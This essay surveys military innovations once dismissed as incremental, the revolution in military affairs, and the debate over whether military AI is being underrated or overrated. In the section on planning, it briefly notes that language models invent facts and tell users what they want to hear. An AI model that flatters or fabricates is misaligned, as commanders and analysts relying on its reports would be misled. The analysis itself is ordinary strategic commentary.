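# Military Innovations Once Dismissed as Incremental, and What They Imply for Military AI

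## Incremental and transformative change in war

Armed forces constantly change their equipment, training and organization, in peace and war. Most of these changes are small. An *incremental* innovation improves how a force already fights without altering its organization, methods or main weapons, such as a rifle with a longer range or a truck that breaks down less often. A *transformative* innovation creates a new way of fighting that defeats forces still using the old one. Soldiers, officials and historians often disagree about which kind a new weapon will turn out to be. Many writers cite the machine gun, the aircraft carrier, radar and the guided bomb as weapons that experts thought marginal until a war changed their minds. People now argue in the same terms about artificial intelligence (AI).

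An incremental change can have important effects. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Japanese navy added wooden fins to its aerial torpedoes so that they would run in the shallow harbor, which the US Navy had not expected. In *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation*, Wirtz (2023) finds it hard to imagine a few pieces of wood having a greater effect on history. The change was still incremental, because the fins only extended to shallow water a kind of attack that torpedo bombers could already make in deep water.

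The same device can be incremental in one army and transformative in another. The tank in 1940 is the usual example. On the Western Front, British and French armored forces were roughly equal to Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. An army that uses such tanks to support infantry at walking pace only improves how it already fights. The German army had instead put its tanks in separate formations that did not have to keep pace with infantry, and had worked out how to combine them with aircraft and radio in fast, deep advances. Germany defeated France in six weeks. *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), by the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich, calls the campaign perhaps the clearest case of its kind and credits the victory primarily to German methods and organization. That judgment cannot be tested directly, but the rough parity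 in equipment makes better machines an unlikely explanation.

### The revolution in military affairs

A revolution in military affairs is a large, fairly rapid change in warfare that combines new technology, methods and organization. The modern idea comes from Soviet officers. By the early 1970s, according to *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* (Adamsky, 2010), they had identified two such periods in the twentieth century: the mechanization of air and ground warfare, and the arrival of nuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. From the mid-1970s they argued that a third had begun. It combined microelectronics, automated command and precision-guided munitions (bombs, shells and missiles that steer toward a target).

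The Soviets called this combination the "reconnaissance-strike complex". *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, lists its parts as wide-area radar, computerized command, and missiles that release guided submunitions. The radar finds a tank column far behind the front, the computers pass its position to a launcher, and the missile arrives before the column has moved on. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, became the theory's best-known advocate. In 1984 he predicted that such developments would increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

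Ogarkov also warned in 1983 against "inertia of thought" and attachment to old ways (FitzGerald, 1987, *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs*). FitzGerald reviewed Soviet military writings of the period and found no evidence of a dispute over new conventional technology, although a popular Western story held that Ogarkov's superiors demoted him for advocating it.

The weapons that alarmed Ogarkov were mostly American. NATO planners expected a Soviet attack in Europe to come in successive waves, or echelons, and they wanted to hit the rear waves before they could reach the front. To do this, they wrote new doctrine, the methods a force officially teaches for fighting. According to Adamsky, Western commanders saw the weapons and doctrine as little more than a new way of attacking the second wave, while Soviet theorists thought the same equipment marked a break in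 the history of war. The Soviet Union gained little from this insight because it never put the theory into practice.

In Washington, Andrew Marshall read the theory. He ran the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office of about a dozen people that compared the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals. Marshall led it from its founding in 1973 until 2015, according to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025, and a Washington Post headline that October reported that he had restored but downgraded it.

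Marshall's staff had noticed the Soviet writings in the 1970s. Around the end of 1990, Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an army officer in his office, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) reprints the resulting assessment, dated July 1992. The assessment draws on expert panels and comparisons with earlier wars. It concludes that a revolution had probably begun but was at an early stage, comparable to the early 1920s in the development of tanks and aircraft. Pentagon officials later replaced the Soviet term "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", mainly because some readers thought the old term referred only to technology.

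Krepinevich had meant something wider. In his account a revolution has four elements, which the tank again illustrates:

- Technological change: engineers develop a strong, compact engine and a radio that fits in a vehicle.
- Systems development: manufacturers turn these into tanks and aircraft reliable enough for a campaign.
- Operational innovation: officers work out a new way to fight with them, such as the rapid armored breakthrough.
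- Organizational adaptation: the army creates units built for that way of fighting, such as the German panzer division.

Krepinevich holds that each element is necessary and none is sufficient. When all four come together, he expects military effectiveness to rise dramatically, often by a factor of ten or more. In most of his historical cases the major powers acquired the new technology fairly quickly, and the ones that fell behind had usually failed to develop the methods and organizations to go with it. A device's *complements* are the things it needs before it has much effect, such as training, organization, communications and supporting equipment.

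Krepinevich also used the four elements to argue that the American victory over Iraq in 1991 did not prove a military revolution, though many observers thought it did. He wrote in The National Interest that American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or created major new organizations, and that they had dropped about as many laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia in 1972 as they did in the Gulf War. He called the Gulf War a glimpse of what might come.

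Some critics objected to the word "revolution". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* (1995) said that it implies a suddenness that is not there. The historian Christopher Lawrence, who reposted one of Marshall's memoranda in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* (2025), has always believed in an "evolution in military affairs" instead. Krepinevich had partly conceded the point. By his count, navies took about half a century to go from wood and sail to steel battleships with turbines, and nuclear forces took about fifteen years to mature. In his view, these changes were revolutionary because of their size and because there came a moment when commanders recognized that their old measures of strength no longer worked. He compared the process to water cooling gradually and then freezing.

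That argument justifies the term, but it is less useful to an official who has to decide what to buy before the change occurs. The 1992 assessment conceded that no event like the fall of France had yet demonstrated the new revolution. Two years later, in a memorandum reprinted as *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall still called it "a hypothesis or conjecture". Militaries have sometimes recognized major changes without the evidence of combat. Krepinevich points out that navies accepted steel and turbines in peacetime, and that hardly anyone needed another war to take nuclear weapons seriously. But even after German submarines had devastated merchant shipping in the First World War, the major navies still tended to discount that kind of submarine warfare.

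### The two errors and what they cost

Officials who must judge a military innovation early can make two kinds of error. They can judge it marginal when it later proves transformative (*false dismissal*), or judge it transformative when it later proves marginal or fails (*false enthusiasm*).

When a country wrongly dismisses an innovation as incremental, the harm it suffers in wartime depends on how long it has to recover. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all caught up with German armored methods within a few years, the Soviet Union after enormous losses, but France had only six weeks. A country protected by an ocean can therefore survive a mistake that would lead to defeat for a country with a hostile army on its border. In peacetime, rivals can reduce an early lead without fighting. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship armed only with big guns, in 1906,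 and by 1910 Germany's building program had partly offset the advantage.

Misplaced enthusiasm for a military innovation wastes money that could have been spent on something else. Late in the Second World War, Germany fielded working jet aircraft, V-1 cruise missiles and V-2 ballistic missiles. But Wirtz notes that the jets were too few to have much impact on the Allied air fleets, and that the missiles needed far more powerful warheads to change the politics of the war.

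In his memorandum, Marshall was willing to shrink American forces further, and even to accept lower readiness in part of them, to free resources for the revolution he expected. He thought the risk tolerable because the United States faced no immediate large threat. He also relayed an account from William Perry, then defense secretary, of an earlier gamble. In the 1970s the Carter administration had cut weapons purchases and readiness but protected research, hoping that later budgets would turn the research into equipment. This produced a "hollow force" at first and a very effective one later. Perry and Marshall could call it a good bet because no major war had come while the force was hollow.

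A *hedge* is a limited investment, such as an experimental unit, that keeps an option open without committing to it. Marshall also favored this approach in his foreword to Krepinevich's assessment, where he suggested war games, field exercises and small purchases of new equipment for experimental units. A hedge reduces the damage from either error, but a country that has only hedged still has to build the full force if the weapon proves transformative, possibly in a hurry.

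### What a skeptic may be doubting

People who call a weapon overrated may mean that it does not work, that it will not matter soon, or that it will never matter much. A single event can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

In November 1917, at Cambrai in northern France, the British army attacked with nearly five hundred tanks and broke the German line on a front of twelve kilometers within hours. The attack showed that tanks could break a trench line. But many tanks broke down, wireless sets had a short range, and British commanders had made no plans to exploit such a rapid success. These were good reasons to doubt that tanks would transform war within a few years, but not to conclude that they never would. Tanks did eventually transform war, though by Krepinevich's reckoning the change from positional to mechanized warfare took a generation.

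Each claim needs different evidence. A trial can show whether a device works. To judge whether it will matter soon, an analyst has to look at the complements: whether commanders have a method for using it, whether units exist to carry out that method, and how fast the organization usually changes. It is hardest to judge whether the device will ever matter, because that also depends on *countermeasures*, the changes in equipment or behavior that an opponent makes to reduce a weapon's effect. Krepinevich expected states to study Iraq's defeat and respond with decoys, tunnels and jamming. The paper *The Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the possibility that two equally advanced forces would cancel each other out electronically, leaving victory to the side better at fighting at the "gut level".

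The strategist Colin Gray doubted that new weapons overturn the basic logic of strategy, with nuclear weapons as one possible exception. In a passage that Wirtz quotes, he wrote that enthusiasts had repeatedly claimed over the past century that their new "toys" would overturn established strategic truth. His standard was severe, because a weapon can leave that logic intact and still destroy an army that has not adapted to it.

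In *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, Daniels (2022) doubted that AI would transform war soon but did not rule out that it eventually could. Applying the four elements to the United States and China, Daniels found fast but uneven technical progress, military systems that were mostly at an early stage, and little sign of new methods. Neither country had reorganized its forces around AI. Daniels expected evolutionary change over the next decade or so, but warned that anyone who dismissed AI offhand risked handing an advantage to a more creative adversary. AI has advanced so much since the article appeared in December 2022 that its technical findings are out of date. Better software does not resolve its doubts about methods and organization, so those still need checking against current evidence.

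### What "military AI" covers

Daniels defines AI broadly, as technologies that let computers perform tasks requiring human intelligence. The term now mostly refers to machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Military AI is the use of such programs by armed forces, and it covers very different jobs.

Target recognition software picks out vehicles, ships or launchers in images from drones and satellites. Decision-support software sorts incoming reports, ranks threats and suggests responses to a commander. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the American effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, depends partly on such tools. Autonomous aircraft, boats and ground vehicles navigate, and in some designs attack, with little or no human control. In cyber operations, AI helps find weaknesses in an opponent's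 software or repair one's own. Staff officers can use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft plans, compare courses of action and play the enemy in a war game. Daniels's list also includes logistics and maintenance, where programs predict which aircraft part will fail next.

Each of these uses has to be judged separately. Someone may reasonably doubt that an autonomous fighter aircraft works well enough to trust, yet trust software that sorts photographs. Even a single program can be incremental or transformative depending on how it is used, as the tank was. Target recognition is an incremental change if analysts use it to do their old job faster. But if a force connects the same program to thousands of cheap weapons and reorganizes around them, its opponents' old way of fighting may no longer work.

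### The four weapons in dates

The dates below depend on what counts as the first example, so the table gives two dates where the choice matters. Machine guns, aircraft flown from ships and guided bombs each took roughly three decades to go from the first example to the first large effect in war. British radar took about five years from its first demonstration.

| Weapon | Invention | First service | First large effect in war |
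|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | 1862 (Gatling, hand-cranked); 1884 (Maxim, automatic) | 1866 (Gatling, US Army); 1889 (Maxim, British Army) | 1890s in colonial wars; 1914 in Europe |
| Aircraft carrier | 1910 (first takeoff from a ship) | 1918 (HMS Argus, first with a full-length flight deck) | 1940–42, from Taranto to Midway |
| Radar | 1904 (German ship detector); 1935 (British detection of aircraft) | 1937–38 (British coastal stations) | 1940, Battle of Britain |
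| Guided bomb | About 1940 (German, radio-guided); 1965 (American, laser-guided) | 1943 (radio-guided); 1968 (laser-guided) | 1972, Vietnam |

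## The case that military AI is being underrated

Some of the people in charge of armed forces say that those forces underrate AI. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth declares that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and tells the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force (Steckler 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

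David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and later directed the CIA, made a harsher version of this argument throughout 2026. He told an audience at the House of Lords on 1 September that America's challenge was "not principally one of technological innovation" but of changing military institutions fast enough to use the technology, UK Defence Journal reported. In 2006 the Army and Marine Corps rewrote their counterinsurgency doctrine, reorganized units and changed their training in the middle of a war. Petraeus called those reforms modest compared with what AI and autonomous weapons now require.

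In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre, executive director at CNAS, argues that the United States has no lasting technological lead in drones or AI and cannot regain one. Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, and companies sell or give away similar tools all over the world. Rivals can therefore compete only on how quickly and how well they use the same tools, so slowness should do more harm than it used to. Scharre adds that this is normal in war, citing political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that the two sides' technology in the land wars of 1956 to 1992 was on average less than three years apart.

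Businesspeople make bolder claims. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, argues that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a third world war. Both have a financial interest in these claims, since Luckey's company sells such weapons and Schmidt's companies make drones that fly in Ukraine. Schmidt had made the case earlier with Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) wrote that those wars had already arrived.

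Few of those who think military AI is underrated accuse American commanders of saying that it does not work. The government's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, an increase of about 24,000 percent in a year, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan responded that the money would not buy an effective force without doctrine. They had already argued in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (March 2026) that some forces treat autonomy as a gadget for doing old jobs faster, while others treat it as a reason to redesign how commanders command. They predicted that if the United States took the first course, it would end up with "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare".

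They complain that a force can buy AI eagerly and still use it only for incremental improvements. Scharre's example is the US Navy's carrier drone. A stealthy combat drone could have let carriers strike from much farther away, but the navy chose a tanker drone to refuel piloted fighters. Scharre thinks it did so to save pilots' jobs.

The Pentagon has since answered part of the criticism. In March, Petraeus and Flanagan wrote that no major command had the job of developing doctrine for autonomous formations. By October, the Pentagon had an Autonomous Warfare Command. Petraeus praised the new command but still called for "urgent revolutionary institutional change" (Livingstone, 2026, *US military needs 'urgent revolutionary institutional change' to prepare for modern war*).

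### The argument from past misjudgment

None of these advocates sets out the historical argument formally. In its usual form it has four premises:

1. Experts judged earlier military innovations by their early versions and concluded that they would matter little.
2. The early versions improved, and some forces learned to use them well.
3. The forces that had doubted or delayed paid for it in war.
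4. Armed forces are now judging AI by its early versions.

If all four are true, armed forces are probably underrating AI and will pay for it unless they change course.

The advocates' precedents do not fit the first premise as well as one might expect. A 2024 essay in OODA Loop used the phrase "another Maxim gun moment" for Ukraine's withdrawal of American Abrams tanks from the front after drones had reportedly destroyed many of them. But the essay also says that the first reports on the Maxim gun correctly predicted the end of cavalry. By that account, the early gun worked very well, and the mistake was to ignore the reports.

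Scharre's cases follow the same pattern. Spain's Armada sailed in 1588 with decks full of infantry for boarding, against an English fleet that had made better use of cannon. The US Navy resisted steam engines in the nineteenth century and went back toward sail after the Civil War. Britain was first with aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. In 1943, despite three years of evidence to the contrary, General Lesley McNair, who commanded the US Army's ground forces, wrote that Germany's armored advance through France had been an aberration and that tanks should support infantry.

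In each of these stories the new device already worked, but the institution either explained the evidence away or fitted the device into its existing way of fighting. So a modified first premise is more defensible: armed forces discount even working innovations when these do not suit the way they are organized. This version also better fits the complaint about drones and AI in 2026.

The third premise also needs some care. Spain lost a fleet, but McNair's army was on the winning side two years later, so his case shows an error more clearly than it shows any resulting harm. Petraeus and Flanagan prefer examples in which the United States suffered heavily. By their account, it took 13 years to abandon a failing strategy in Vietnam, by which time the public had stopped supporting the war, and eight years to develop a workable one in Afghanistan. But those were failures to adapt strategy and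 had little to do with new weapons.

Advocates of military AI can also cite a past success, the US Navy's adoption of aircraft carriers. In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Daniels points out that the Navy learned in about two decades, through war games and exercises at sea, to treat carriers as its main striking force. The United States was the leading power before and after that change, which Daniels calls rare. He warns that AI will be harder to absorb because every service can use it and no single service is responsible for it.

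A reader can doubt several of these cases and still accept the conclusion. (The cases also leave out weapons that enthusiasts called revolutionary but that failed.) The argument depends only on the claim that judging a technology by today's version is unreliable when the next version will be much better. The faster the technology improves, the less reliable such a judgment is, and while guns, aircraft and ships improved over years, AI models have improved substantially within months.

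### How quickly the doubts went out of date

The best-documented example comes from mathematics. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of new problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. Leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest problems might remain beyond AI for several more years.

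In July 2025 Epoch added a harder set of 50 problems, Tier 4, to FrontierMath. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each turning several weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch suggested on its website that some might stay unsolved for decades. The best score at the time was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

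The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that 12 Tier 4 problems were corrected and seven removed in June 2026. Errors in the questions may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise. The revision changed or removed only 19 of the 50 problems, and Astra would still score above 80 percent if all seven deleted problems counted as failures. Scores were also rising before the revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Grok 4 at 2 percent in July 2025 (connection errors affected eight of its 48 attempts) and Gemini 3 Pro at 19 percent later. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, but Claude Fable 5, from its competitor Anthropic, had reached 90.2 percent before Astra.

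AI progress has also surprised forecasters outside mathematics. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

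| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
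| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the largest miss, almost three decades. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent. Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has a commercial interest in AI, but on this point he was more accurate than the median of a thousand researchers, which is a reason to check advocates' claims rather than simply discount them.

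Todd's explanation of these errors also suggests how an organization can misjudge an early version without being prejudiced against it. Benchmark scores tend to grow multiplicatively, so a model that doubles its score from 2 to 4 percent has made as large a step as one that goes from 10 to 20, but most observers still see it as a failure. Todd also admits hedging between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it, when the faster trend was the right guide.

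Forecasters have not always been this far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, respondents expected 40 percent and the result was 40.7. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low. People who follow AI professionally also make mistakes. Of 69 predictions in the annual State of AI Report between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The evidence supports a tendency to underestimate progress, strongest over longer periods and among people outside the field. Most generals and defense officials are outside the field, and they plan over long periods.

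Military schedules make the problem worse. According to *The Autonomous Battlefield*, the Pentagon normally needs at least 15 months to revise its core doctrine. The best Tier 4 score rose from 5 percent to 97.6 percent in 14 months. Even a perfectly accurate account of what AI could do, written at the start of a revision in July 2025, would have been badly out of date before the manual appeared. This is the strongest support for the fourth premise because it doesn't assume that anyone in uniform is stubborn or ill-informed.

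### Which military tasks the gains reach

An obvious objection is that mathematics problems are not military tasks. Test scores can also mislead. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, depending on the software that connected it to the test. So an armed force with poor software and scattered data should not expect a laboratory's results. The value of the gains therefore has to be judged task by task.

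Benchmark results carry over most directly to cyber operations, because the test and the job are so similar. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in a program for a benchmark is doing much of what a military hacker does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Anthropic delayed releasing its model Mythos because it feared that criminals or hostile states would use it for attacks. Scharre notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that comparable abilities would be freely available within 12 to 18 months. A military hacker still needs a way into the particular network, and the defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own flaws first.

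Writing software is nearly as close a match. Ukrainian units update their drones' software every two weeks, and a force with good coding models and few programmers could plausibly do the same. However, a model that sets a record in one skill may not lead in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on Epoch's combined measures, Astra leads in mathematics but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

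The gains should also help with intelligence analysis and planning, though by an amount that is harder to predict. Much of a headquarters' work is reading reports, filling in forms and turning data into briefings, and computer-use tests include similar tasks. American commanders used Claude during the 2026 war with Iran, through a targeting system called Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, conclude that AI "is now at the heart of American warfighting". But a war plan, unlike a FrontierMath problem, has no single right answer that a program can check in seconds, and its faults may appear only when people carry it out. Language models still invent facts and tend to tell users what they want to hear, as Scharre warns, and a planning staff has few quick ways to catch either problem. Data can also be a bottleneck. In 2024 the manager of an army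 AI program called Linchpin said the army's data was unlabeled and "spread out all over the place".

Small autonomous drones benefit least from these gains. Frontier models run in data centers full of specialized chips. A cheap drone has room for only a small processor and battery, and it often cannot reach a data center because the enemy is jamming its radio link. The best object-detection models that fit on such hardware perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler, and models that can reason about a scene take longer than combat allows. Training data is also scarce. The driverless-car company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of recordings from the places where its cars operate, and no army has anything similar for a battlefield it has not yet fought on. The enemy will also try to fool the drones with decoys and smoke.

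A better model also doesn't supply the other things a weapon needs to be effective. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI's abilities, but that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Armed forces may show the same lag between what the software can do and what it changes. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, illustrates this with the US Army's fitness test, which the army took 12 years to replace.

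Advocates see that lag as a reason to start early, although skeptics can cite it as a reason for patience. If software improves in months while factories, training and doctrine take years, a force that waits for finished AI before starting on the rest will have the software long before it can use it. Steckler is much more cautious than Petraeus about what AI has achieved so far, but agrees about the timing. He expects that a major war would remove most of the bureaucratic and political obstacles, but it would not quickly create a supply of drone parts from outside China or officers who had already practiced a new way of fighting.

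## The case that skepticism about military AI is well founded

Starting early is good advice only if officials can tell which new weapons deserve it, and American officials have often guessed wrong. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University reviews several weapons that their sponsors called revolutionary. Lin, who once worked on defense policy for the House Armed Services Committee, concludes that the United States is often far too optimistic about what a new technology will do in the short run.

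### Revolutions that failed to arrive

A railgun uses magnetic fields along two parallel rails, instead of gunpowder, to fire projectiles. The US Navy hoped to hit targets more than 200 nautical miles away with one, and an official at the Office of Naval Research called the gun a "revolutionary leap". Test shots exceeded five times the speed of sound, but heat wore out the barrels quickly, the gun needed so much power that it fired slowly, and ships had little electricity to spare. The Navy canceled the program in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

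The Navy has since returned to the railgun. *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* (Trevithick, 2026) reports at least one new round of test firings. According to Task & Purpose, each ship in a planned class of battleships would carry a railgun, if the Navy ever builds the ships. So the railgun's history is good evidence against sponsors who promised a working gun soon, but it can't show that the gun will never work.

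The Airborne Laser was a modified Boeing 747 carrying a powerful chemical laser, meant to be fired at ballistic missiles just after launch. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the Air Force, suggested it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates, as defense secretary, asked how anyone would use it. A fleet of 747s would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace, waiting for a launch. The Pentagon mothballed the aircraft in December 2011.

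The US Army lost far more money on Future Combat Systems, an early-2000s plan for light brigades in which a network would connect crewed vehicles, robots, sensors and guided weapons. It spent at least $19 billion before the program was cancelled. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, adds that the Army had already begun to redesign its units around this equipment, which never matured.

Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, thinks an older case is the most instructive. In the 1950s the Army expected to fight its next war with nuclear weapons small enough to use on the battlefield. It replaced each division's regiments with five "battle groups" that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack. It also reworked its doctrine, command arrangements and supply system to suit these "Pentomic" divisions. But these weapons proved politically unusable, and the battle groups were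 too small to keep up a long conventional fight. The experiment lasted nearly a decade, and Plummer writes that the Army was less ready for its real missions throughout.

The Pentomic divisions show that an army can reorganize around new weapons and become worse, which complicates the view that armed forces mainly fail by refusing to reorganize. The Army had the new weapons, wrote new methods for them and built new units to carry out those methods, which is roughly what Krepinevich's four elements require. The reorganization failed because the Army had guessed wrong about the kind of war it would fight.

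Plummer therefore wants the Pentagon to delay any reorganization around AI until the people who use the tools know and trust them, and in the meantime to use AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, training and administration, where Plummer expects useful but evolutionary gains. But some technologies show their full value only after a force has reorganized. The way France and Britain used tanks in 1940 showed little of what a panzer division could do. Plummer partly answers this objection by asking for more field experiments, in which soldiers could work out what new doctrine AI might need.

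### Why sponsors promise too much

Lin gives several reasons for the pattern, and the simplest is money. Programs compete for funding, and Congress is unlikely to get excited about a weapon that does the old job slightly better. "Everything is framed as transformational because what's the alternative?" he asked in an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026). Program managers also have little reason to volunteer bad news, since a program that loses its funding early never gets the chance to prove itself.

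Many sponsors sincerely believe their own forecasts. Lin cites psychological research on motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" of welcome evidence but apply a much higher standard to unwelcome evidence, asking "Must I believe this?" Military culture adds to the problem because officers learn to accept a mission and carry it out. RAND researchers found that managers of Future Combat Systems thought they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. In the 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that a shield against Soviet missiles was so desirable that engineers would solve any problem. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on that program but deployed no defensive weapons from it.

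Some problems also get harder faster than technology improves. Lin's example is locating everything on a battlefield. A computer must combine each sensor's reports with all the others. In his made-up numbers, each added sensor doubles the work, so if computers doubled in speed every two years, a force could add only one sensor every two years without slowing the calculation. This is a good reason to doubt promises of perfect knowledge. In practice, though, tracking software can save time by accepting approximate answers, and a force can do a lot with those.

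A weapon with enthusiastic sponsors can still succeed. The sponsors of stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons had the same incentives, and Lin credits those weapons with much of the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. Because sponsors praise good and bad programs alike, officials can learn little from their praise and have to look at test results instead.

Lin leaves AI off his list of disappointments because he thinks it is a different kind of technology. He calls a railgun or a missile "artifactual", a piece of hardware with a physical effect. AI is mostly "architectural", since it helps people organize the hardware they already have. He compares it to the shipping container, a plain steel box that transformed trade because ships, cranes and trucks all adopted the same standard. Barrel wear and electrical power limited the railgun, while the limits on AI are more often economic and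 organizational. Engineers can also change software without retooling a factory. The railgun is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will work, though Lin hears the same sales language about both.

He would judge each use of AI separately. As a success, he cites an Air Force program that monitors parts on more than 3,000 aircraft and predicts which will fail. As a failure, he describes an experimental program that had learned to recognize a missile from images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. In another test, marines got past a recognition system by hiding under cardboard boxes or turning somersaults. Both tests are several years old, and current systems might do much better. But a commander could not have guessed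 from the missile program's confidence score that it was failing, which is a good reason to test any successor under unfamiliar conditions.

### The fallacy of the last move

A weapon can work as its designers promised and still disappoint a government that expected a lasting lead. In 1969 the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, described this mistake as the fallacy of the last move, the belief that one new weapon will settle a competition for good, as if the opponent would not respond.

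Lin's main example is the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which the United States deployed in the early 1970s. It let one missile drop several nuclear warheads on widely separated targets. American officials saw it as an answer to Soviet missile defenses and the growing number of Soviet missiles. They assumed the Soviet Union would need a generation to make equally small warheads. In 1971 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird called MIRV the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons.

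The Soviet Union soon had its own MIRVs, and its missiles could each carry more warheads than American ones because they could lift heavier loads. The United States lost its lead and, worse, both countries became less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs 200 missiles and has only 100. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and have 80 left. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire first.

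Lin thinks the fallacy is tempting because it lets a busy official consider a problem solved and move on. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that leads are short in conventional war too, because armed forces quickly copy and counter new technology (The Signal, 2025). Scharre's view that the United States cannot regain a lasting lead in AI fits this pattern.

The prospect of rivals soon having the same AI is a strong argument against expecting it to give the United States permanent superiority, but a much weaker argument that AI will not matter. MIRV changed the nuclear balance for decades, and the American mistake was to think that only one side would have it. A short lead can also last long enough to win a campaign, as Germany's did in France in 1940. If a government expects its rivals to have the same AI soon, it has reason to prepare to face it, whatever it decides to buy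 for itself.

### When innovation weakens a force

The failed programs above mostly wasted money. A military innovation can do worse and leave a force less able to fight than before. In his dissertation, *Military Magic*, Kendrick Kuo, now a professor at George Mason University, studied when this happens.

He answers that the danger is greatest when a country's commitments grow while its military resources shrink. Senior officers then have more to do than they can afford, so they gamble on a radically new capability that is supposed to do it more cheaply. To pay for the gamble, they cut older capabilities. When war comes, the new capability cannot carry out every mission alone, the old ones are gone, and units have to relearn methods their service had abandoned.

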